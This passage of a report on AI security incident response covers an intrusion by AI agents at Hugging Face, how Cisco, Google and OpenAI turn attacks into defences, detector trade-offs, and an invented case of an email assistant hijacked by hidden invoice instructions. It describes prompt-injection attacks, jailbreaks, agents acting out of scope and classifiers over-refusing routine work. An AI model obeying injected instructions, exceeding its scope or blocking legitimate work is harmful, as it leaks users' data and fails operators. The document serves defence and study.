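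The scale of an attack can also help the defender. Kaspersky notes that legitimate software rarely produces hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes. An agent that makes thousands of attempts produces many errors, so a simple rule that raises an alert's priority when errors multiply might have exposed this one earlier. An attacker could tell its agents to slow down, but that would at least give the defender more time.

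### The Cloud Security Alliance's advice

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on the same day as Hugging Face's timeline. Hundreds of chief information security officers reviewed it. The post-mortem credits three measures in the response: replacing credentials on a large scale, using AI to reconstruct events, and "immutable infrastructure", which means replacing a compromised machine with a clean copy instead of repairing it.

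The alliance also lists signs that an intruder may be an AI agent, including many actions running in parallel, repeated actions, routes that a human would be unlikely to take, and log entries that refer to things the model has made up. A responder could use these signs to recognize early on that the intruder will move quickly. They are less useful for detecting an attack, because ordinary automated software also repeats actions and runs tasks in parallel.

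The alliance's main recommendation is that companies treat each of their own agents as a privileged insider with strict limits, much like an employee with access to important systems. A checklist lists actions for the first week, month and quarter. This advice would have been more useful to OpenAI than to Hugging Face, whose problem was somebody else's agents. The alliance also raises unresolved questions about who is liable for damage caused by an autonomous agent and whether insurance covers it.

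The alliance expects less from ordinary security than Hugging Face does. It says that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents, whereas Hugging Face's priorities are mostly familiar measures, such as short-lived credentials and narrow access rights, together with faster detection. The security company Elastic says that its detection rules already cover the types of behaviour seen in this attack, though it has an interest in saying so.

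This intrusion cannot settle the disagreement, because the agents benefited from several basic mistakes, including the shared administrator account and the alert that paged nobody. A company without those mistakes might still have failed to stop agents that could find unknown flaws and try thousands of approaches. But the agents would have needed to find more unknown flaws, and each failed attempt would have given the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. The 84 refused operations are modest evidence for ordinary access controls, which stopped the agents in some of the places where Hugging Face had set them up properly.

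## How quickly can an attack be turned into a protection?

Hugging Face closed the routes that the intruders' malicious datasets had used within three days of the intruders' last recorded action. It could act quickly because the faults were in its own software, so its engineers could find and change the code responsible. When a model obeys a hidden instruction, there is no equivalent piece of code to correct. The operator has to get a classifier or the model itself to resist the attack, and variants nobody has written yet, without blocking ordinary work.

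Most operators follow roughly the same cycle. After someone notices a new attack, a team reproduces it and generates variants. The team then builds a filter or retrains a model, tests the change on harmless traffic, releases it gradually and watches for errors. Cisco, OpenAI and Google have each described how they do this, but none has published enough to show how well it works.

### Choosing which attacks to work on

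Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe the system Cisco uses to protect its customers' AI applications. They accept that no known method stops every new attack, so, as in malware defence, they aim to respond before an attack becomes common. One part of the system collects and assesses threats, another stores and labels data, and a third releases updates.

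Every night, software gathers the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each threat a priority *P* from 0 to 5:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source, and *E* mainly how easy the attack is to carry out. An attack that scores 5 on everything gets a priority of 5. If the same attack first appears in an unreviewed research paper with a credibility of 1, its priority falls to about 3.7. The lower priority is sensible because many published attacks are never used outside the laboratory, but it may delay the response to a serious attack because of where it appeared. A language model drafts a report on each high-priority threat, and an analyst checks it against the original source.

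Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google finds attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its group of office products that includes Gmail and Docs. Google uses human red teams and automated red teaming, pays outside researchers, and monitors public reports. It also invites some researchers to attack features before release. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know it, record its technique and likely impact in a catalogue, and assign it to a team. Reproducing the attack matters because a screenshot on social media may show something that happened only once.

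Reports also differ in urgency. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

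### An attacker that rehearses

OpenAI also looks for unreported attacks on its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after Atlas launched, describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent.

The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as an email with hidden instructions. A simulator runs the agent on a task that includes the email and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the email and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attacks, so the attacker improves with practice. The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show users.

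In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Other attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks, focusing on those it still failed to resist, and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since a successful attack can expose a gap in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

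The account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI also does not say how long the update took or how many real attacks it stopped.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published seven months later, gives some of the missing success rates for a stronger attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, which earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

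GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, practising on a simulation before trying the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order. This suggests that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, although OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system. New safeguards for the machine were still in testing when OpenAI published the results.

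One type of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections. But a model may do better against the attacker it trained with than against a new one. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 did much worse in the benchmark that Schneier quoted the same month, though that test used indirect injections and gave attackers 15 attempts. The Decoder pointed out that about 3.8% of OpenAI's own "stronger" injections still worked. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 20 attempts.

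### Many examples, few tricks

One example of an attack is rarely enough to train a classifier or a model. Google uses a system called Simula to generate synthetic variants of each attack in its catalogue, and holds some back for testing. Cisco's software applies each known technique to a list of harmful goals, so Cisco doesn't have to wait for enough real examples. When analysts find a new technique, they add it to the software as a plug-in.

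The only figure Gavish gives for Google's process is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation. He does not say what the starting point was or how much the extra data improved the defences. The extra data may not have helped much, because thousands of attack variants can all rely on the same trick.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding more successful attacks leads to a better defence. The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's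 larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, but the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in only 27.5%.

The test was small. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the difference is 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 the team chose because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection also did worse in two of the other three set-ups, but only by one or two tasks, and it did better by one task in the third. These results are fair evidence that a larger collection need not give better protection, but they only weakly support the claim that it makes a model less safe.

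He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing the same few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, the team's own system, rewards new techniques instead. It uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works and keeps a collection of the techniques found so far. A score *E*, from 0 to 1, estimates how well this collection explains a new attack. A successful attack receives a bonus of 1 − *E*, so rewording an old technique earns almost no bonus, and a failed attack earns none. Adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against models trained this way.

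Google's practice of holding back variants for testing does not remove this problem. If all the variants come from one attack, a model can pass the test by learning that attack's trick. A harder test would hold back whole techniques, so that the test uses tricks that were absent from training.

### A quick filter or a retrained model

Cisco's fastest response is a signature, a rule that flags text containing a particular pattern. Its analysts write these rules in YARA, a tool that security teams have long used to recognise malware. A signature needs no training and always gives the same result for the same text. Before releasing one, Cisco can run it over all its stored prompts and see exactly which results change.

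Signatures are also easy to evade, because an attacker can reword the text or, as in the attack on Grok, encrypt it. Trained detectors can have similar weaknesses. Swanda and colleagues cite a study in which attacks that inserted unusual characters got past some well-known protection systems up to 100% of the time.

Even a filter that is easy to evade can be worth having for a while. Suppose attackers try a new injection 100 times a day and it works 5% of the time. If retraining the model takes two weeks, they succeed about 70 times before the new version is ready. A filter that arrives after one day and blocks 80% of attempts would reduce this to about 18. But if the attackers take three more days to find a wording that evades the filter, the total rises to about 58, so the filter prevents only 12 successes.

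Google's fastest measures include blocking text patterns and setting rules about what Gemini may do. A central policy system controls when Gemini must ask for confirmation, which web addresses it may show and which tools it may use one after another. Staff can change these settings without retraining anything. For example, a rule could prevent Gemini from sending an email straight after reading a document from a stranger. An attacker could not get round this rule by rewording the document, so a quick fix does not have to be easy to evade. However, the rule would also stop Gemini from reading a stranger's document and replying to it, which some users want it to do.

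Retraining can protect against attack wordings that nobody has listed, but it can also change how the model behaves on ordinary tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, one open model completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and 15% after one common form of it. The researchers suggest that a retrained agent may learn to give up whenever a document contains something that looks like an instruction. PIPETTE's training method largely avoided this problem, and one of its models completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original model. OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and found its normal abilities unaffected.

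Updating a detector to catch one attack can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. One of them compares each prompt with a collection of harmless and malicious examples. The team replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones resembling an attack it kept missing:

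| Model | Target attack caught, before | Target attack caught, after | Eleven other attack types caught on average, before | Eleven other attack types caught on average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On three of the models, most operators would probably accept the trade-off. On Mistral, the update made everything worse, including detection of the attack it was meant to catch. An operator that tested only the new attack on Llama 3 would have seen a perfect result and missed the losses elsewhere. Google tests its features with and without each new defence. This is a good way to measure what the defence adds, but the test has to include old attacks as well as the new one.

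### Ninety real alerts among 10,000 false ones

The next step is to find out how often a new detector flags harmless material. If an assistant reads 1,000,000 harmless documents and 100 attacks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate raises 10,000 false alerts and 90 real ones. If an analyst spent two minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. If the assistant refused to read flagged documents, users would face 10,000 unnecessary refusals.

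A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it looks only at the flagged documents, wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones and correctly confirms 90% of the attacks. That leaves 100 false alarms and 81 real attacks, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are real. The second check can also be slow, because it looks at only 1% of the documents. Even if it costs 50 times as much per document as the first, it raises the total cost by only about half. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers save money in a similar way by putting a cheap check first.

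However, adding the second check lets 19 attacks through instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake security training material for attacks, for instance, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirmed half of them, 5,000 false alarms would remain.

The false positive rate may be wrong if the operator measured it on documents unlike those the detector sees in use. Tehabsim and colleagues adjusted their detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, then tested them on real conversations with chatbots. The detector in the table above flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in those conversations, depending on the model. An operator expecting 50,000 false alarms in a million documents would have had between 116,000 and 272,000.

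Adjusting the detector on real conversations brought the rate back to about 5% but also made it less sensitive. On Llama 2, the share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With a false positive limit of 1%, no detector of this kind caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, so the 90% in the example above is generous. These were research detectors on small models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial ones may do much better, but the attackers in these tests had not adapted to the detectors at all.

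Mislabelled test data can also hide a detector's true error rate. Suppose one in 200 of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a 0.5% false positive rate, while a detector that missed them would look better. Cisco therefore combines labels from several language models, human reviewers and other sources, and sends borderline cases to people.

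### Silent trials and staged release

Even good test data can miss something customers do every day, so Cisco runs a new detector in shadow mode, where it examines real traffic without blocking anything, and compares its results with those of the current version. Anthropic did the same with its newer constitutional classifiers.

A silent trial can measure false alarms well because real attacks are so rare. In the example of a million documents, the detector flags 1.009% of them, almost the same as its 1% false positive rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without working out which alerts are real. But the trial is a poor way to measure detection for the same reason. A trial on 10,000 of the documents would probably include only one attack, so the operator has to measure detection with attacks of its own. The new detector also doesn't protect users during the trial, which is another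 reason to put a quick filter in place first.

After the trial, Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually. If an update wrongly flagged 20% of harmless documents, releasing it to 1% of traffic would block 2,000 of every million harmless documents instead of 200,000. Cisco keeps the old version running unchanged beside the new one, so it can move customers back immediately. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution with past failures of security software, including the July 2024 CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

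A staged release is most likely to catch errors that are frequent or easy to see. If a detector wrongly blocks one document in 10,000, a small first group of customers may not notice, but the error could be serious for a hospital or law firm whose documents all contain the phrase that triggers the detector. Cisco continues to monitor detection and false positives after release and can correct some errors with a new signature.

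### How long the cycle takes

Cisco says its staged release of a new model takes from several days to several weeks. It describes signatures as fast but gives no typical time. The other two companies do not give times for either kind of fix:

| System | How it finds attacks | Quick response | Slower response | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Nightly search of research and security sources, plus its own research | Signatures | Retrained detectors | Days to weeks for a model release; no detection or false positive rates |
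| OpenAI's Atlas | An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning | Changes to monitoring and instructions | Retrained agent | None in December 2025; some success rates for later models in July 2026 |
| Google Workspace | Red teams, paid outside reports and public disclosures | Changes to settings | Retrained detectors and Gemini | 75% more synthetic data generation; no attack success rates |

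The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a rare case in which the dates are known. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days of the model's release that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic therefore withdrew it from the public entirely. The government lifted the ban 19 days later, and the model returned on 1 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

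By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The 19 days also included negotiations with the government, so the training and testing may have taken much less time. No customer could use the jailbreak while the model was offline, and few operators can work under these conditions. The classifier raised more false alarms on routine coding, which fits CNAS's observation that developers facing powerful attacks often overcorrect and block harmless requests. Anthropic took longer to reduce false alarms in biology, and its update came on 7 August, about two months after the release.

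Someone also has to check that a fast fix works. The UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. In an earlier project on biological weapons, the institute attacked OpenAI's prototype safeguards again each time OpenAI strengthened them. Repeating the attacks takes more time, but without doing so the operator may know only that its fix stops the original attack.

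### Attacks found and attacks stopped

OpenAI says its automated attacker finds new strategies before they appear in the wild. Even so, this could have little effect on users, because real attackers might never have tried those strategies, or might succeed with a simple one that the automated attacker did not explore. The clipboard attack on Atlas, for example, came from a member of the public two days after launch, and OpenAI's account of the December update does not mention it.

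A count of blocked attempts would be better evidence, but it could mislead. One criminal retrying the same email could account for 10,000 blocks, and so could false alarms. Attackers may also move to another product after a fix, so a good defence could reduce the count.

An operator could run each new detector over traffic from before the fix to find out whether anyone had used the attack before the operator knew about it, and how long customers had been exposed. Cisco already scans its stored prompts with new signatures to look for gaps and false alarms, and the same scans could answer these questions. They would miss prompts that customers do not let Cisco keep and attacks worded differently enough to escape the signature.

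## What preparation do practitioners say they lacked?

An operator can search old traffic for a newly discovered attack only if it kept that traffic and knows which of its systems to search. Studies since 2020 suggest that many organisations do not meet these conditions. Most of these studies cover ordinary companies that build or use AI systems, rather than the few large AI laboratories that publish incident reports.

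### Interviews in 2020 and 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25 of 28 organisations, from large companies to government bodies, lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning models. The researchers, all from Microsoft, interviewed a model developer and someone responsible for security at each one. Their detailed results instead give 22 of the 25 organisations that answered. The better-known figure seems to count as unprepared three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily, but the proportion is nearly nine in ten by either count.

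Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already safe against attack. Kumar and colleagues also found no established way to investigate a compromised model or to isolate one that other software depended on. Microsoft could take Tay offline, but a company may not be able to do that with a model running on its customers' devices.

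Three years later, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* why companies still had so few defences against known attacks. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited on the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored models for attacks.

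Lack of knowledge only partly explained the missing defences. Several participants said that nobody was responsible for protecting the models, and some assumed it was the security team's job. A data scientist in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds". Others had no time, or worked for clients who would not accept a defence that made a model less accurate. The study covered 21 freelancers, so it cannot show how common these problems were, but it gives plausible reasons why publishing more research had not led to more defences.

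### What had changed by 2026

Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reported on a survey of 536 IT and security practitioners by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. It repeated several questions from 2025:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The security team helps govern the organisation's AI | 68% | 76% |
| The organisation has a formal AI risk programme | 35% | 36% |
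| Poor visibility of where the organisation uses AI models and what they expose | 56% | 63% |
| The organisation trusts vendors to manage their own AI risks without an audit | 27% | 47% |

More security teams had become responsible for AI, but the number with a formal programme for managing it had barely risen. In a separate survey of 57 security leaders, 50% said their organisation had such a programme. Because that sample is small, the true gap between leaders and practitioners could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. One respondent said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

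These results are not directly comparable with the 2020 interviews, which asked different questions. Still, awareness has clearly grown, and MITRE's ATLAS now provides the kind of shared attack catalogue Kumar and colleagues asked for. In the SANS survey, 42% reported seeing attacks on AI models. This figure is uncertain because people who do not know where their organisation uses models would struggle to recognise attacks on them.

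### The gaps that remain

An inventory of models is more useful if it also lists what each one can read, change and send. This is difficult for agents, which often use an employee's login or a shared software account. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reported a NewCore survey in which most companies could not revoke an agent's access in one step, partly because agents used borrowed identities or had no owner. Cancelling a borrowed login may also lock out the employee who lent it.

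Many organisations lack a clear owner for AI security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals. The head of security or a central security team was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of their organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the job with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet assigned it. Organisations that had not assigned it were about twice as likely to have no dedicated protection for any part of their AI systems as those where the head of security was accountable. The unassigned group was small, and a general neglect of security may explain both the missing owner and the missing protection, so appointing an owner might not be enough.

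*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often rely on vague instructions telling the model to be secure, or leave security to users who cannot fully assess the risks. It recommends ready-made protections, such as sealed environments for running code, that developers can add without being security experts.

Many organisations also keep too few records to reconstruct what an agent did. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, while only 49% could audit every action. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 21% let agents act without approval and could not audit everything they did. A survey by Salt Security, which sells security software, found that only 12.5% fully tracked their agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's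 *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The gap between these figures suggests that the results depend heavily on how a survey words the question and whom it asks.

In the Salt Security survey, 17.5% could interrupt an agent automatically. Others may be able to do so by hand, but this takes longer, and the person on duty has to know how. Many enterprises have had reason to interrupt an agent. In a survey reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), roughly two thirds had seen one act outside its intended role. In the talk *Guardrails Gone Wild*, Chamorro, head of security at the AI cloud company Together AI, recommends automating both the return to an earlier version and the quarantine of vulnerable models. Chamorro also says testing has to be continuous because attackers change their methods faster than companies release software.

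Finally, Piao, Li and Woods found that over a third of AI vendors give outsiders nowhere to report a problem. Reporting channels matter most to teams that do little monitoring, and some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed relied on clients to tell them when a model went wrong. A published address is easy to set up, but somebody has to read the messages and have the authority to act on them. For example, Adversa reported the Grok flaw to xAI, but xAI did not fix it promptly.

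### What an AI incident plan adds

Most companies with a security team already have a plan for ordinary break-ins. Guidance on adapting these plans to AI is recent. Japan's government published the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in January 2026. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in a US government presentation, *AI Incident Management*.

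One of the most detailed guides comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the usual cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends similar additions, particularly to the logs. The main ones are:

| Ordinary plan | Addition for an AI system |
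|---|---|
| List machines and software | List models, standing instructions, data sources and tools, with an owner for each model |
| Record logins and network traffic | Record prompts, exact answers, retrieved documents, tool calls, user approvals and the model version |
| Disconnect an infected machine | Disable one of the model's tools, or return to an earlier model |
| Copy the disk as evidence | Copy the assistant's memory and searchable documents too |
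| Remove malicious software | Remove planted documents and memories, and check whether the attacker's text has entered training data |
| Install a fix and test it | Repeat the attack, and check that the model still does its ordinary work |

Investigators need a record of the model's exact answers because a model can respond differently to the same input, so running the request again may not show what happened. Logging prompts and answers also creates risk, because they contain private information and make the log worth stealing. CoSAI advises deciding what to keep, and for how long, when designing the system.

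CoSAI also suggests deciding in advance who is responsible for each decision. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the decision, and legal staff are consulted. It recommends discussing a pretend incident every quarter and practising the technical steps. Practice could reveal problems like the one at Hugging Face, where an alert never reached the staff on call.

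### An email assistant that forwards data

Suppose a company gives its 2,000 employees an assistant that can search their email, remember their preferences and send messages. The company runs the assistant but rents its model from a supplier. The incident below is invented, but most of the steps come from CoSAI's guidance.

At 09:10, an alert shows that the assistant has sent 40 messages to an outside address that nobody at the company had used before. The analyst on duty finds the assistant's owner in the inventory, and the owner confirms that no new feature explains the messages. The cause could still be a fault rather than an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker, though those incidents predate assistants like this one. The company has to stop the messages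 whatever their cause.

At 09:20, the incident commander tells an engineer to disable the assistant's sending tool. Employees can still use the assistant to search and write drafts. The team has practised this step and knows that it also stops automatic replies to customers, so two people start replying to customers by hand.

CoSAI advises copying evidence before containing an attack, but here the team disables the tool first, because waiting would let more data leak and disabling the tool destroys no evidence. The team then copies the logs and the assistant's memory and settings before deleting anything.

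By 11:00, the logs show that the assistant had retrieved the same email, a supposed invoice with hidden instructions, before sending each of the 40 messages. The email had reached 300 employees. The assistant had read it for 58 of them and forwarded data for 23. Without a record of retrieved documents, the company might have had to treat all 300 mailboxes as exposed.

For nine of the 23, the assistant also saved a note in its memory to copy future invoices to the outside address. If the team deleted only the email, the assistant could start forwarding again once sending was restored. The team removes the notes, quarantines the email, blocks the address and changes every password that appeared in the forwarded messages. Legal staff work out whom the company must notify. The company also sends the hidden text to the model's supplier, which can look for the same attack on other customers.

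As a lasting fix, the team requires the assistant to get the user's approval before it writes to a new outside address. The team also adds a filter for hidden text and tests it by repeating the attack on a copy of the system. The approval step is switched off for this test because it could stop the attack even if the filter failed. If the attack still worked 5% of the time, a single test would usually miss it, and the team would need about 60 independent tests for a 95% chance of detecting it. The team also tries reworded versions of the attack and checks that the assistant can still forward an email when a user asks.

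On Thursday, the company restores sending for 100 employees and watches the logs closely. Everyone else gets it back the following Monday. Within two weeks, the company reviews why 40 messages went out before the alert. It decides that three employees' assistants writing to the same new address should be enough to trigger an alert.

### Duties to report

Most of the legal duties in a case like this depend on what was lost, regardless of whether an AI system lost it. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have laws on reporting data breaches, and that the European Union has separate rules for personal data, critical infrastructure and financial firms. The company would probably have to report the incident if the forwarded emails contained customers' personal data, but probably would not have had to if the filter had stopped the attack.

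Rules specific to AI are narrower. California's reporting law covers only developers of the most advanced models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the Cloud Security Alliance expected this requirement to take practical effect in 2026. But the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the reporting requirement may have little effect before then. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

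There is also no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, according to July 2025 industry guidance quoted in a February presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Two companies could therefore experience the same attack and disagree about whether to report it.

### Warnings between operators

Operators also share warnings voluntarily. They publish general accounts of attacks and privately give other companies more specific clues, such as network addresses and payment details. Anthropic does this when it finds campaigns to copy its models. CoSAI recommends submitting reports of new attacks to ATLAS and sharing attackers' methods without identifying the victims.

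An operator has good reason to withhold details that would expose customers' data or its own detection methods, or give imitators working instructions. But withholding details can also hide the operator's mistakes, and a warning without specific clues may give the recipient nothing to search for.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and response plans third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, as they disclose, but mainly from those on testing, auditing and monitoring agents.

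In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Anadolu Ajansı's list of signatories (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

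Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement was too weak. The agreement sets no deadlines, which is a serious problem for alerts in particular. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took only hours to gain wide access, so a warning the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

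The White House has set deadlines, but for a different purpose. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The commitments are voluntary, but an auditor with access to logs could still check for incidents that a company never reported.

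### Has sharing stopped attacks?

There is good evidence that warnings lead to fixes. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after researchers reported it, and Anthropic trained a classifier against the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. Nobody knows whether criminals would otherwise have used either attack.

The evidence that warnings between operators stop attacks is much weaker. Sharing information with other companies helped Anthropic identify some of the laboratories copying Claude, but the chikungunya platform was back within days of a joint takedown. Anthropic did not report what app stores and other AI companies did with its findings about the dating apps. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only after the July intrusion ended.

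There seems to be no published case of one AI operator's warning clearly stopping an attack on another. Some cases may have gone unreported, since a company that blocks an attacker early has little to announce and may want to protect its source. Sharing warnings should be most useful when an attacker moves between companies, as Zhipu did after Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it. Operators could measure the benefit by publishing how many warnings they received, how many matched accounts on their own systems, and how many of those accounts they had not already found.
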